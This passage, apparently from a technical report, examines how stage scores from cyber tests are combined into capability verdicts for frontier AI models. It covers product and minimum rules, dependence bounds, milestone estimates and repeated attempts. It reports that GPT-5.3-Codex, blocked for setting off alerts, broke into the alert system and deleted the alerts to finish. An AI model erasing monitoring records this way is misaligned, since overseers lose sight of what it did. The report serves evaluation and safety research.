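| 0.9 | 7 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

If three parts have the same score and the threshold is 0.5, the choice of rule changes the verdict for any score from 0.21 to 0.79. With seven parts, the range widens to 0.09 to 0.91, which covers most scores that a test is likely to produce. As the number of parts grows, the lower limit approaches 0 and the upper limit approaches 1.

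An evaluator who has established that the attack needs every stage can ignore the part of the disputed range below *T*. With three stages and a threshold of 0.5, only scores from 0.50 to 0.79 remain in dispute, and the verdict there depends on how strongly success at one stage correlates with success at the others. If success at any one of the three is enough, the disputed range is 0.21 to 0.50, and the verdict depends on whether the alternatives fail independently.

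Real scores are rarely equal, but the product formula still works if *s* is their *geometric mean*, the *n*th root of their product. With three stages, the product rule requires a geometric mean of 0.79 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.74 at a threshold of 0.4. GPT-5.2-Thinking's geometric mean is 0.75, so it crosses only the lower threshold, as in the verdict table. An ordinary average would be misleading because models with the same average can have different products. GPT-5.2-Thinking's average is 0.78, and a model with scores of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.34 would have the same average but a product of only 0.34.

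### How finely to divide an attack

Because the limits depend on *n*, an evaluator can change a verdict by dividing the same attack into more stages. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a system for scoring the difficulty of attack scenarios that divides offensive skill into six capabilities and 21 sub-capabilities, which gives a realistic range for *n*. A model that scored 0.9 on everything would have a product of 0.53 with six stages, which crosses a threshold of 0.5, but only 0.11 with 21. Irregular considered splitting one of the six capabilities, intelligence gathering, into three but decided against it for this version, and it describes the level of detail as a trade-off between precision and practicality.

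Whether a finer division is a mistake depends on where the new scores come from. Irregular publishes one score for vulnerability research and exploitation together. An evaluator might treat finding a flaw and exploiting it as two stages and use that score for both. For GPT-5.2-Thinking, the product would then be 1.00 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.53, or 0.34. The model would miss the 0.4 threshold it crossed before, only because the evaluator had counted the same difficulty twice.

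The correct way to divide a stage is to measure the chance of finding the flaw, and then the chance of exploiting it in the runs where the model found it. These might be 0.89 and 0.90, which multiply to 0.80, so the product for the whole attack remains 0.42.

The minimum rule has the opposite problem. Its result doesn't change when an evaluator copies a score, but it can rise when an evaluator correctly divides a stage. Suppose evasion consists of getting in unnoticed and then staying unnoticed, each with a 0.73 chance of success once the previous step has succeeded. These chances multiply to the original 0.53. If the evaluator lists the two steps separately, GPT-5.2-Thinking's lowest score becomes 0.73, and the model passes a threshold of 0.6 it would otherwise miss. The evaluator should therefore fix the list of stages, along with the rest of the tree, before testing.

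SOLVE+ uses a rule that falls between ignoring the number of steps and multiplying the scores for all of them. It scores the difficulty of a test, usually from 0 to 10, instead of the ability of a model, so the hardest step has the highest score. To combine *n* steps, Irregular raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score, adds the results, subtracts *n* − 1, and takes the natural logarithm. The hardest step largely determines the combined score, and the others add a little. Two steps scored 3.0 combine to 3.7, and three combine to 4.1.

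Irregular grades a scenario as easy up to 3.9 and medium from 4.0, so adding a third step of the same difficulty moves the scenario from easy to medium. In Irregular's worked example, a ten-step operation modelled on a Russian espionage group, the hardest step scores 3.4 but the whole operation scores 5.4. A separate allowance for planning and coordination accounts for about 0.8 of the difference, and the other nine steps add about 1.2. The operation would be graded easy under a rule based only on the hardest step. Irregular calls the combined score coarse and publishes each step's score beside it.

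### What the minimum rule needs from a test

The minimum rule bases the verdict on the lowest score across different tests. This makes sense only if the tests are equally demanding relative to what the attack requires. Otherwise, the lowest score may reflect the hardest test rather than the weakest skill.

Irregular's categories do not clearly meet this condition. The company grades its challenges from "strawman" to "expert" using SOLVE, the predecessor of SOLVE+. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* reports that, across 16 challenges in a public hacking competition, differences in SOLVE score accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge, measured on a logarithmic scale. But SOLVE covers only finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and the article excludes network attack simulation, so a "medium" evasion challenge may be harder or easier than a "medium"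 vulnerability challenge. Irregular also points out that the tasks that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for AI models.

A category's score also depends on its mix of challenges. Suppose a model solves 90% of medium evasion challenges and 20% of hard ones. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the model scores 0.55 and passes a minimum threshold of 0.5. If 70% of the challenges are hard, it scores 0.41 and falls below the threshold. Reporting a separate score for each difficulty level avoids this problem. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* does this, using a fixed set of tasks at each level.

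An evaluator who cannot make the tests equally demanding can set a separate pass mark for each skill, based on what the attack requires. An attack on a lightly monitored network might need 0.7 for vulnerability research but only 0.4 for evasion. The model crosses if it passes every mark. With those marks, all four results in the first table would cross, including the December result for GPT-5.2-Codex. Like the minimum rule, this method requires the model to have every skill, but it doesn't treat 0.5 in one test as equivalent to 0.5 in another, and the evaluator still has to justify each mark.

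### What the product rule needs from a test

The product rule requires each score to be the probability of passing that stage in a real attack, given success in the earlier stages. An average over challenges could estimate this probability if the challenges were a fair sample of the targets an attacker would face and each one began where the previous stage left off. Irregular's challenges begin with a stated goal, details of the environment and instructions for using the tools. A real attacker has to work some of this out, and may reach a later stage having already set off an alarm.

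The categories also overlap. Irregular says that network attack simulations typically require several skills, including reconnaissance and writing malicious code. An evasion challenge requires the model to complete a task and avoid detection, so a model can fail it without being noticed. Suppose the model completes the underlying task 80% of the time and goes unnoticed in two-thirds of those runs. Its evasion score is 0.53, which already includes the difficulty of the task. Multiplying by 0.80 again would count the task twice and give 0.43 instead of 0.53. Where categories overlap, the product is too low and the minimum may be closer to the truth.

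Average scores also don't show whether success at one stage is related to success at another. A model that averages 0.5 on each of two stages completes both in 25% of attacks if the stages are independent, in 50% if it succeeds on the same half of the targets at both, and in none if it succeeds at the second stage only on targets where it fails the first. The category scores are the same in all three cases, so the evaluator needs results for each target to tell them apart.

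Adding very easy questions to a test can change a product verdict. Irregular's lowest grade of challenge, "strawman", checks only that a model can follow simple instructions. If each category had included as many of these as it had other challenges, and every model had solved them all, each score would move halfway to 1.00. The evasion score for GPT-5.2-Thinking would rise from 0.53 to about 0.77. If the evaluator left the threshold at 0.5, all four results in the first table would cross it under the product rule, with products from 0.56 to 0.69, whereas none did with the original scores.

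Moving the threshold halfway to 1.00 as well would not fully solve the problem. A threshold of 0.4 would become 0.7, and GPT-5.2-Thinking, which crossed the original threshold with a product of 0.42, would miss the new one with 0.69. The minimum rule would give every model the same verdict as before, because moving every score and the threshold halfway to 1.00 does not change which scores are above the threshold. Taking the best alternative would also preserve the verdicts, but the independent-OR formula can change them and, like the product, needs real probabilities.

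## Do the calculated scores match success on whole attacks?

Multiplying stage scores does not reliably predict how often a model completes a whole attack. The result tends to be too low when stages succeed or fail together, or when the model finds a route that the evaluator didn't list. It tends to be too high when the evaluator left out a stage that the attack requires. Published tests include both errors.

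### Conditional and separate scores

The product rule is exact if each score is *conditional*, meaning that it measures how often the model passes a stage after passing all the earlier ones. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a three-stage attack. Fifty get through the first stage, 40 of those get through the second, and 30 of those get through the third. The conditional scores are 50/100, 40/50 and 30/40, or 0.5, 0.8 and 0.75. When multiplied, the fractions cancel to 30/100, or 0.3, which is the share of attempts that completed the whole attack.

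Evaluators rarely have conditional scores, because they usually test each skill separately. An evaluator who multiplies the scores is therefore assuming that the stages are independent.

Real attacks can break this assumption in either direction. A badly maintained network may be both easy to enter and poorly monitored, so a model that gets in is also more likely to stay unnoticed. But a model might instead get in by a method that sets off alarms, which would make it less likely to stay unnoticed afterwards.

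### Limits when the dependence is unknown

An evaluator who doesn't know how the stages are related can still calculate the lowest and highest success rates that the separate scores allow. For *n* stages that the attack needs (AND), the limits are:

max(0, sum of scores − (*n* − 1)) ≤ chance of completing every stage ≤ lowest score

For alternatives, any one of which is enough (OR), they are:

highest score ≤ chance that at least one works ≤ min(1, sum of scores)

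The opening example, with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, shows where the AND limits come from. If 100 attempts were each tested at every stage, even after failing an earlier one, there would be 20 failures at the first stage, 20 at the second and 50 at the third. If no attempt failed at more than one stage, 90 would fail and 10 would succeed, which gives the lower limit of 0.1. The upper limit is the minimum score, 0.5, which applies if every attempt that fails at the first or second stage also fails at the third.

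If the same three scores belong to alternatives, the lower limit is 0.8, reached when the weaker alternatives succeed only on attempts where the strongest one also succeeds. The upper limit is 1, because 210 successes are enough to cover all 100 attempts.

The best alternative's success rate is therefore the lowest possible for an OR, just as the minimum is the highest possible for an AND. The product and the independent-OR formula each give one value within the corresponding range.

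These limits can settle some verdicts even when we don't know how the stages are related. In the example, the upper limit under AND is 0.5, so the model misses a threshold of 0.6, but it could pass or miss a threshold of 0.4. The limits become less useful as the number of stages grows. With ten stages at 0.9 each, the true success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

### Easy and hard targets

Stages can be dependent across targets even if they are independent on each target. Suppose half of all targets are easy, with a 0.9 chance of success at each of three stages, and half are hard, with a 0.1 chance at each. Averaging over all targets gives every stage a score of 0.5.

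| | Score at each stage | All three stages succeed | At least one of three succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy targets | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| Hard targets | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| True average over all targets | 0.5 | 0.365 | 0.635 |
| Calculated from the average scores | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The product of the average scores is 0.125, but the model completes the attack on 36.5% of targets, nearly three times that rate. With a threshold of 0.3, the product rule would wrongly place the model below it. The minimum rule gives 0.5, which is too high but would correctly place the model above the threshold. If the three stages were alternatives, the independent-OR formula would overstate the success rate, giving 0.875 instead of 0.635.

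The conditional scores show the source of the error. Half of all attempts pass the first stage, and nine in ten of those are against easy targets. The model therefore passes the second stage 82% of the time after passing the first, and the third stage 89% of the time after passing the second. Multiplying 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 gives 0.365, the correct success rate for whole attacks.

The evaluator can avoid the error by multiplying the scores for each kind of target and then averaging the results. This requires results for the same kinds of target at every stage, which separate sets of challenges don't usually provide. The evaluator also has to know the mix of targets an attacker would face. An attacker who recognised the easy targets and ignored the rest would succeed 73% of the time.

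### The milestone method

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of the product estimate. It examines the *milestone method*, which Phuong and colleagues had proposed for tasks that a model rarely completes. The evaluator divides a task into milestones that the model must reach in a set order, has the model attempt each one with the earlier ones already complete, and multiplies the success rates.

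The milestone method needs fewer runs than testing the whole task. If a task has five milestones and the model passes each 40% of the time, it completes the task in about 1% of runs. An evaluator who ran the whole task 100 times would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no successes. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the evaluator would expect about 40 successes at each. Even if the evaluator used all 500 attempts on the whole task, the typical error would be about 44% of the true rate, compared with 28% for the milestone method.

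The product rule requires conditional scores, which come only from attempts that start where the model itself has passed the earlier milestones. Højmark and colleagues started each attempt from a randomly chosen run of this kind, whereas Phuong and colleagues used a solution written by a person. In the example of easy and hard targets, starting from a human solution on every target would give 0.5 at each stage, and multiplying these scores would again give the wrong answer of 0.125.

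Højmark and colleagues used ten multi-step tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The tasks involved working in a terminal, running Python code, and solving logic and maths problems. GPT-4o attempted most of them and GPT-3.5-turbo attempted some easier ones. For each task, the team compared 100 runs from start to finish with an estimate based on 100 samples per milestone.

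The team graded the full runs in two ways. The stricter method required the model to submit the right value for every milestone, in the right order, as well as the right final answer. Under this method, the estimates were well calibrated, and the true success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. The other method counted only the final answer. Under that method, the estimates were consistently too low, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks.

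The milestone method underestimates success when a model can complete the task in more than one way, because it counts only the prescribed path. If a model follows that path in 22% of runs and reaches the same answer another way in a further 15%, the method estimates 22% when the true rate is 37%. In attack-tree terms, the evaluator has left out an OR. Multiplication worked well when only one route was permitted.

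None of the ten tasks was a cyberattack, and the models are now old. However, Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps depended heavily on one another, which should have favoured the method. They expected the underestimate to be larger in complex real-world work, where there are more ways to reach a goal.

They also tested a method in which a human expert helps the model. At each step, the expert goes through several possible actions, starting with the one the model considers most likely, and picks the first that would make progress. If the expert picks the *i*th action, the evaluator multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). This factor is 1/2 even when the model's first choice is right, so ten correct first choices in a row would give an estimate of about 0.001 for a model that might almost never fail. The method underestimated the success rate on every task,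 and its estimates bore little relation to the true rates.

### Routes that the testers did not intend

Models also leave the prescribed path in cyber tests. OpenAI found two cases when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex on its Cyber Range. In one, the model was supposed to get past a network's defences without setting off too many alerts. It set off too many and was blocked, but then found a way into the system that held the alerts, deleted them and completed the task. An evaluator who scored "avoids setting off alerts" as a required stage would have recorded a failure there and multiplied the other stages' scores by a low number, even though the attack succeeded.

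In the other scenario, the model was meant to recover a password by exploiting a flaw in a server's encryption. It found the password in the traffic to a logging service instead. OpenAI closed both unintended routes and tested the model again. The model still solved the encryption scenario, this time through the intended flaw, but failed the alert scenario, which it had solved before.

Both routes existed because of oversights in the test environment, though OpenAI considered the model's behaviour realistic. Real networks contain oversights too, and an evaluator cannot list them all in advance. A tree that includes only the intended route tends to underestimate a model that is good at finding other routes.

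### CyScenarioBench and the missing skill

The calculated scores can also err in the opposite direction, as Irregular's results show. Besides the challenges that produced the three category scores, the company runs CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. To complete one, a model has to plan the operation, choose between next steps, keep to constraints and recover when the system is in an unexpected state. The table compares the CyScenarioBench results with the figures calculated from the category scores.

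| Model and assessment | Product | Limits under any dependence | Success on scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | 0.31 | 0.08 to 0.49 | None solved |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.53 | None solved |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first assessment | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.56 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in the Astra assessment | 0.41 | 0.30 to 0.51 | 0.27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

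All five results fall outside the limits, so dependence between the three skills alone cannot explain the mismatch. Either the scenarios need a different set of skills, or the category scores do not measure how well the model performs those skills within a scenario. Chance may also contribute, because there are few scenarios.

The zeros are the hardest to attribute to chance. If GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest success rate that its category scores allow, 0.11, it would fail 30 independent runs in a row only about 3% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the scenarios require a skill that the three categories don't measure, such as *orchestration*, the ability to decide what to do next and keep a long operation on course.

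A scenario from OpenAI's own Cyber Range shows how an isolated challenge can leave this skill out. The model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of it, work out how it behaved and then exploit the server. An ordinary challenge would have included an instruction to analyse the program. Earlier models solved the scenario only when OpenAI gave them specific technical details, while GPT-5.3-Codex solved it without help. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios at least once, but none in CyScenarioBench. Success on one set of whole attacks therefore doesn't guarantee success on another, so an evaluator needs to check which set is closer to the threshold's wording.

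GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer test of whether having every listed skill is enough. The model had solved all 22 single-skill challenges at least once, so an evaluator who asked only whether it could ever do each task would score every stage at 1.00, and both AND rules would predict success. But in Irregular's first assessment of the model, it solved only 7 of 11 scenarios even once. Its success rate across all attempts averaged 28%, which implies about 44% on the seven scenarios it could solve. Irregular listed orchestration among the model's remaining weaknesses and found that it performed worse when a task required sustained, coherent reasoning or quick decisions.

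Adding orchestration as a fourth stage would not make the product match the observed success rate for every model. To bring GPT-5.6 Sol's product down from 0.41 to the observed 0.27, orchestration would need a conditional score of about 0.66. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it would need a score of zero. GPT-6 Astra's category scores multiply to 0.52, but Irregular measured an average success rate of 59% on the scenarios. Orchestration would therefore need a score of 1.13, which is impossible because a conditional score cannot exceed 1.

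Astra's result suggests that its evasion score, the only one of its scores below 1.00, understates how well it can do what the scenarios require. Some scenarios may need no evasion, or only the easier kinds. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for a missing skill. Astra attempted ten scenarios, so each accounts for 10 points of its average, and the 7-point gap between 52% and 59% is less than one scenario's worth. GPT-5.6 Sol's first result, by comparison, was 17 points below its lower limit, or nearly two scenarios' worth.

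If an evaluator chooses a fourth score to make the product match the scenario results, the match is not evidence that the product rule works. To test the rule, the evaluator would need to measure orchestration separately or use the corrected formula to predict the results of scenarios not used in the correction.

### When a stage score doesn't carry over to real targets

A complete list of stages can still give a misleading result if the tests are easier than the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 91% on Irregular's vulnerability research challenges but solved only 19 of 197 challenges, about 10%, in FrontierCyber, where the model must reach an objective on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware. Irregular plants no flaws in these systems and does not tell the model where to look.

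If an attack required finding a new flaw in a system like these, 0.10 might be a better score for vulnerability research than 0.91. With the model's other scores unchanged, the product would fall from 0.50 to about 0.05 and the minimum from 0.56 to 0.10. Vulnerability research would replace evasion as the lowest-scoring stage, so the choice of test would also change where an evaluator told defenders to concentrate.

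FrontierCyber doesn't give one overall success rate for real targets, because the result depends on which systems Irregular includes. On a later version with 226 challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, and Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which shows that predicted difficulty can be a poor guide to what a model will find difficult.

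### "The Last Ones"

"The Last Ones", a whole-attack test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), records how far a model gets as well as whether it finishes. It simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it starts after the intruder has gained access to the network. The network has a deliberately built attack path and no active defenders, and models are not penalized for triggering alerts.

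AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares results on this range with results on isolated tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest isolated tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth when AISI removed the limit on its computation. Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

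The minimum of the isolated scores would be close to 1.00 for both models, which greatly overstates how often they finished. Multiplying success rates over 32 steps can explain the gap even if the models lack no skill. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at about 98.4% of steps to finish 60% of attempts, and 96.3% to finish 30%. Six isolated tasks are too few to distinguish between these rates, or even to rule out 90% per step, at which a model would finish only 3% of attempts.

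The range results are imprecise too, since three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.65. The isolated tasks also differ from the steps of the range, so the comparison shows only that near-perfect scores on isolated tasks are compatible with frequent failure over a long attack. It cannot show that the product rule is correct.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported newer results from a joint assessment with AISI. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), reached step 11. The best two models finished 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts, while Kimi K3 finished one.

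These averages are not success rates. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) scores the range as the proportion of steps completed. On that scale Kimi K3 would get 17/32, or 0.53, although it completed the whole attack in only 10% of attempts. With a threshold of 0.5, the two figures would give opposite verdicts.

The two figures together help show where attempts fail. The next table shows the average progress each completion rate would imply if all 32 steps were equally hard.

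| Model | Attempts finished | Implied success per step | Predicted average step | Actual average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 6 and 7 of 10 | 0.984 to 0.989 | 25 to 27 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.93 | 12 | 17 |

The models got further than the calculation predicts. Kimi K3's nine unfinished attempts ended after about 15 steps on average, compared with about 10 if every step had been equally hard. This suggests that the later steps stop more attempts than the earlier ones. Some attempts may also have run out of computing budget.

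The minimum rule predicts completion well only if most of the difficulty lies in one step, and an evaluator needs the results of individual attempts to know whether it does. A completion rate of 0.10 could mean that nine attempts in ten fail at one step and the model always passes the others. The lowest conditional score would then be 0.10, the same as the product. But the model could also pass each of the 32 steps 93% of the time, and then the lowest conditional score would be 0.93 while the product would still be about 0.10.

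Even those results may not show which skill is missing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the technical skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long operation. The two models performed similarly on isolated tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but on the range GLM-5.2 got only about as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. A rule based only on the isolated scores would have rated GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 about equal. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than isolated tasks.

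A stage score can be too low for the attack being predicted, as Kimi K3's results show. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on about 20 of the 41. If that zero were used as its exploitation score, both AND rules would predict that it could never complete an attack. But it completed "The Last Ones" once, because a weakly defended network doesn't require such advanced exploits. CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, vulnerable company networks by itself if someone directed it to and it already had access.

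That condition means a range result may cover only part of the route a threshold describes. If a model gains access to a network half the time, and completes 60% of attempts once inside, its success rate for the whole operation is 30%. Active defenders could lower that rate further.

### A harder range with no planted route

AISI has since built a range that removes some of these simplifications. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range, a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberate attack path. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

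Irregular's category scores did little to predict such a large difference. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the minimum rose from 0.51 to 0.52 and the product from 0.41 to 0.52. One reason may be that GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94% and 85% in two of the categories, which left little room for a better model to score higher. The difference was clearer on FrontierCyber, where both models still failed most challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% to GPT-6 Astra's 38%. Single-skill tests that are too easy can therefore hide a large difference in whole-attack performance under either the minimum or the product rule.

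Another reason may be that evasion, which held down Astra's score under both rules, mattered less on this network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. An evaluator who counted evading human defenders as a required stage would therefore have included a stage that this attack did not have.

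The models also had an easier start than AISI intended. Zorz describes a configuration error that let them reach protected internal systems without first compromising the machines on the outside of the network. If a model would compromise those machines half the time, correcting the error would halve its success rate, unless it found another way in. Before comparing a calculated score with a whole-attack result, an evaluator therefore needs to check the record of each run and rebuild the tree from the stages the model actually had to pass.

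## Allowing for repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again, so a success rate for one attempt may understate the danger. Assessors should state whether a verdict covers a single attempt or a *campaign*, meaning a series of attempts at the same goal. Thresholds can leave this unclear. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example, does not specify how many attempts a model may make at each system or how much computing power it may use.

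### What a failure costs the attacker

Suppose an attack has three stages, and the model has an independent 0.3 chance of success each time it attempts one. Its chance of getting through all three without a failure is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. The minimum rule gives 0.3.

Now suppose the attacker can make ten stage attempts in total. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start (*full reset*), the attack succeeds only with three successes in a row. The chance that the first three attempts all succeed is 0.027. A failure followed by three successes has a chance of 0.0189, so the chance of finishing at any later attempt is 0.0189 times the chance that the attacker had not finished before that failure. Adding the chances for attempts three to ten gives 0.155.

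If the attacker keeps every completed stage (*full retention*), any three successes among the ten attempts are enough. The probabilities of zero, one and two successes are 0.0282, 0.1211 and 0.2335, so the probability of three or more is 0.617.

| What a failure costs | Chance of completing the attack within ten stage attempts |
|---|---|
| The whole campaign | 0.027 |
| All progress (full reset) | 0.155 |
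| Progress since a checkpoint after the first stage | 0.355 |
| Only the attempt itself (full retention) | 0.617 |

The model crosses the 0.5 threshold only under full retention, where its success rate is more than twice the minimum of 0.3. The minimum limits the success rate only for a single pass, in which the attacker gets one try at the hardest stage. In a campaign, the attacker may get several. Even under full reset, the success rate can exceed 0.3, but this takes 20 attempts, compared with seven under full retention.

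In practice, an attacker might usually keep a foothold after a failed step but occasionally alert defenders, who would then shut the attacker out for good. If each failure had a one-in-five chance of ending the campaign, the full-retention figure would fall from 0.617 to 0.28. An evaluator therefore needs both the model's test scores and evidence about how defenders respond to failed attempts.

The verdict should also define an attempt. Under full reset, ten complete passes, each running until it fails or finishes, have a 1 − 0.973^10 = 0.24 chance of at least one success. This is higher than 0.155 because a pass takes 1.39 stage attempts on average, so ten passes use about 14. An attacker who will accept any target can also make one pass at each of many. With 100 targets and independent results, the chance of at least one success is about 0.94.

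### What a record of failures can rule out

When a model fails every test, the evaluator has no success rate to put into these calculations. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what such a record, a "clean sheet", implies about a campaign. In the paper's model, an agent must pass *k* milestones in a fixed order. Checkpoints divide the milestones into segments, and a failure returns the agent to the start of its current segment. Full reset means there is only one segment, and full retention means there is a checkpoint after every milestone.

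They find an upper limit on the chance of finishing within *B* attempts by counting the possible positions of the successes that complete the task:

- Full reset: (*B* − *k* + 1) × the product of the milestone probabilities
- Full retention: the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *B* × the same product

In the three-stage example, an unbroken run of three can start at any of eight positions among ten attempts, so the upper limit under full reset is 8 × 0.027, or 0.216, compared with a true probability of 0.155. Under full retention, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts out of ten, so the limit is 3.24, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The limits are much tighter when success is rare, as a test with no successes suggests it is.

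Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their model to results from Phuong and colleagues' milestone tests, in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. The task tested self-proliferation, such as an agent's ability to set up its own infrastructure, rather than a cyberattack.

Forty failures do not show that success is impossible. An agent with a 0.088 chance at every milestone would fail all 40 runs 2.5% of the time, so the record does not rule it out at 97.5% confidence. Such an agent would complete one uninterrupted pass with a probability of about 0.00006. Under full reset, the upper limit on the chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof covering every combination of milestone probabilities that the record leaves open extends this to 185 attempts. Under full retention, the limit stays at or below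 1% for only 10 attempts.

An evaluator who wrongly assumed full reset could therefore badly underestimate an agent's chance of success. If the agent with a 0.088 chance at each milestone kept its progress, it would finish within 169 attempts more than 99% of the time.

More testing helps much less when the attacker keeps progress between attempts. The table shows how many attempts the results support at 1% risk and 97.5% confidence when no test succeeds, without the computer-assisted extension.

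| Milestones | Failures at each | Attempts under full reset | Attempts under full retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Doubling the failures at each of four milestones from 10 to 20 allows about 14 times as many attempts under full reset, but fewer than twice as many under full retention.

All these figures depend on the paper's *transport assumption* that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is no higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. The agent must also have no other route to the goal. Evaluators cannot check the transport assumption with these tests, and it fails if the agent learns from its mistakes or reaches a milestone in a more favourable state than the one they prepared.

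The independence assumption can also fail when attempts share a hidden cause, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues illustrate with two milestones. In a three-stage version, suppose every attempt succeeds in 30% of campaigns and none succeeds in the rest, perhaps because of how the target is set up. Tests that each start with a fresh campaign would give 0.3 for every stage. Assuming independence, the probability of success would then be 0.027 for a single pass and 0.617 for ten attempts under full retention, but the true probability is 0.3 in both cases. The calculation would therefore understate the danger of a single pass and overstate the danger of a ten-attempt campaign.

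### Scoring by at least one success

Some published scores already allow for repeated attempts. OpenAI runs each Cyber Range scenario 16 times and records a pass if the model succeeds at least once. This is a substitution rule, with the 16 trials as the alternatives. If the trials are independent and a model has a 5% chance of succeeding in each, its chance of a pass is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%.

The company scores its other two cyber benchmarks differently. For capture-the-flag challenges, it reports *pass@12*, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, estimated from 16 runs. For CVE-Bench, it reports *pass@1*, the success rate for a single attempt, estimated from three runs. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would score 56% under the Cyber Range rule, 46% under pass@12 and 5% under pass@1. The lowest of the three benchmark scores would therefore depend as much on the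 scoring rules as on the model's skills.

OpenAI uses first-attempt scoring for CVE-Bench to measure consistency. A model that needs many tries costs more to use, and defenders may notice repeated attempts to find and exploit flaws. First-attempt scoring therefore suits a threshold that requires reliable or stealthy operation. If an attacker can afford repeated failures and make them without being noticed, it is more appropriate to count a task as solved when at least one attempt succeeds.

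At least one success in 16 trials is also weak evidence of reliability. A model with a 17% chance of success per trial would pass about 95% of the time, so the score would hardly distinguish it from a model that succeeds on every trial.

Using such scores for separate stages assumes that an attacker who fails at one stage keeps the progress made in earlier stages. Suppose a model has a 5% chance at each of three stages, and the evaluator gives each stage its 16-trial score of 0.56. The product is 0.18, so an attacker who gets up to 16 tries at every stage and keeps all progress would succeed about 18% of the time. An attacker who gets 16 attempts at the whole sequence, and must start again after each failure, would succeed only about 0.2% of the time.

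*CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity AI model, calls scores such as pass@12 legitimate upper bounds for managing risk, but argues that they cannot share an axis with pass@1 scores measured at a fixed computing budget. Such upper bounds hold only under the test's conditions, because an attacker with more attempts, better tools or a larger budget could do better.

### Why retries may help less than the formula predicts

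The 56% figure holds only if the model has a 5% chance of success on every scenario. If a model averages 5% over 20 scenarios because it always solves one and never solves the others, it will still pass only that one after 16 trials.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports GPT-5.6 Sol's results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. The model solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt had been independent with the same chance of success, it would have solved about 96% within four. Instead, it tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Given three more attempts at the tasks it first failed, it solved about 29% of them.

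An evaluator should therefore measure success after several attempts instead of calculating it from an average first-attempt score. The choice can change the verdict even for a strong model. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, but Irregular reported that it solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. With a threshold of 0.6, the model falls just short on its average score but passes on the share of scenarios it solved at least once.

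### How the computing budget changes the score

Even one attempt can contain many retries. A model with a large computing budget can test an idea and, if it fails, try another before the attempt ends. Evaluators usually set this budget in *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, or in turns, time or money.

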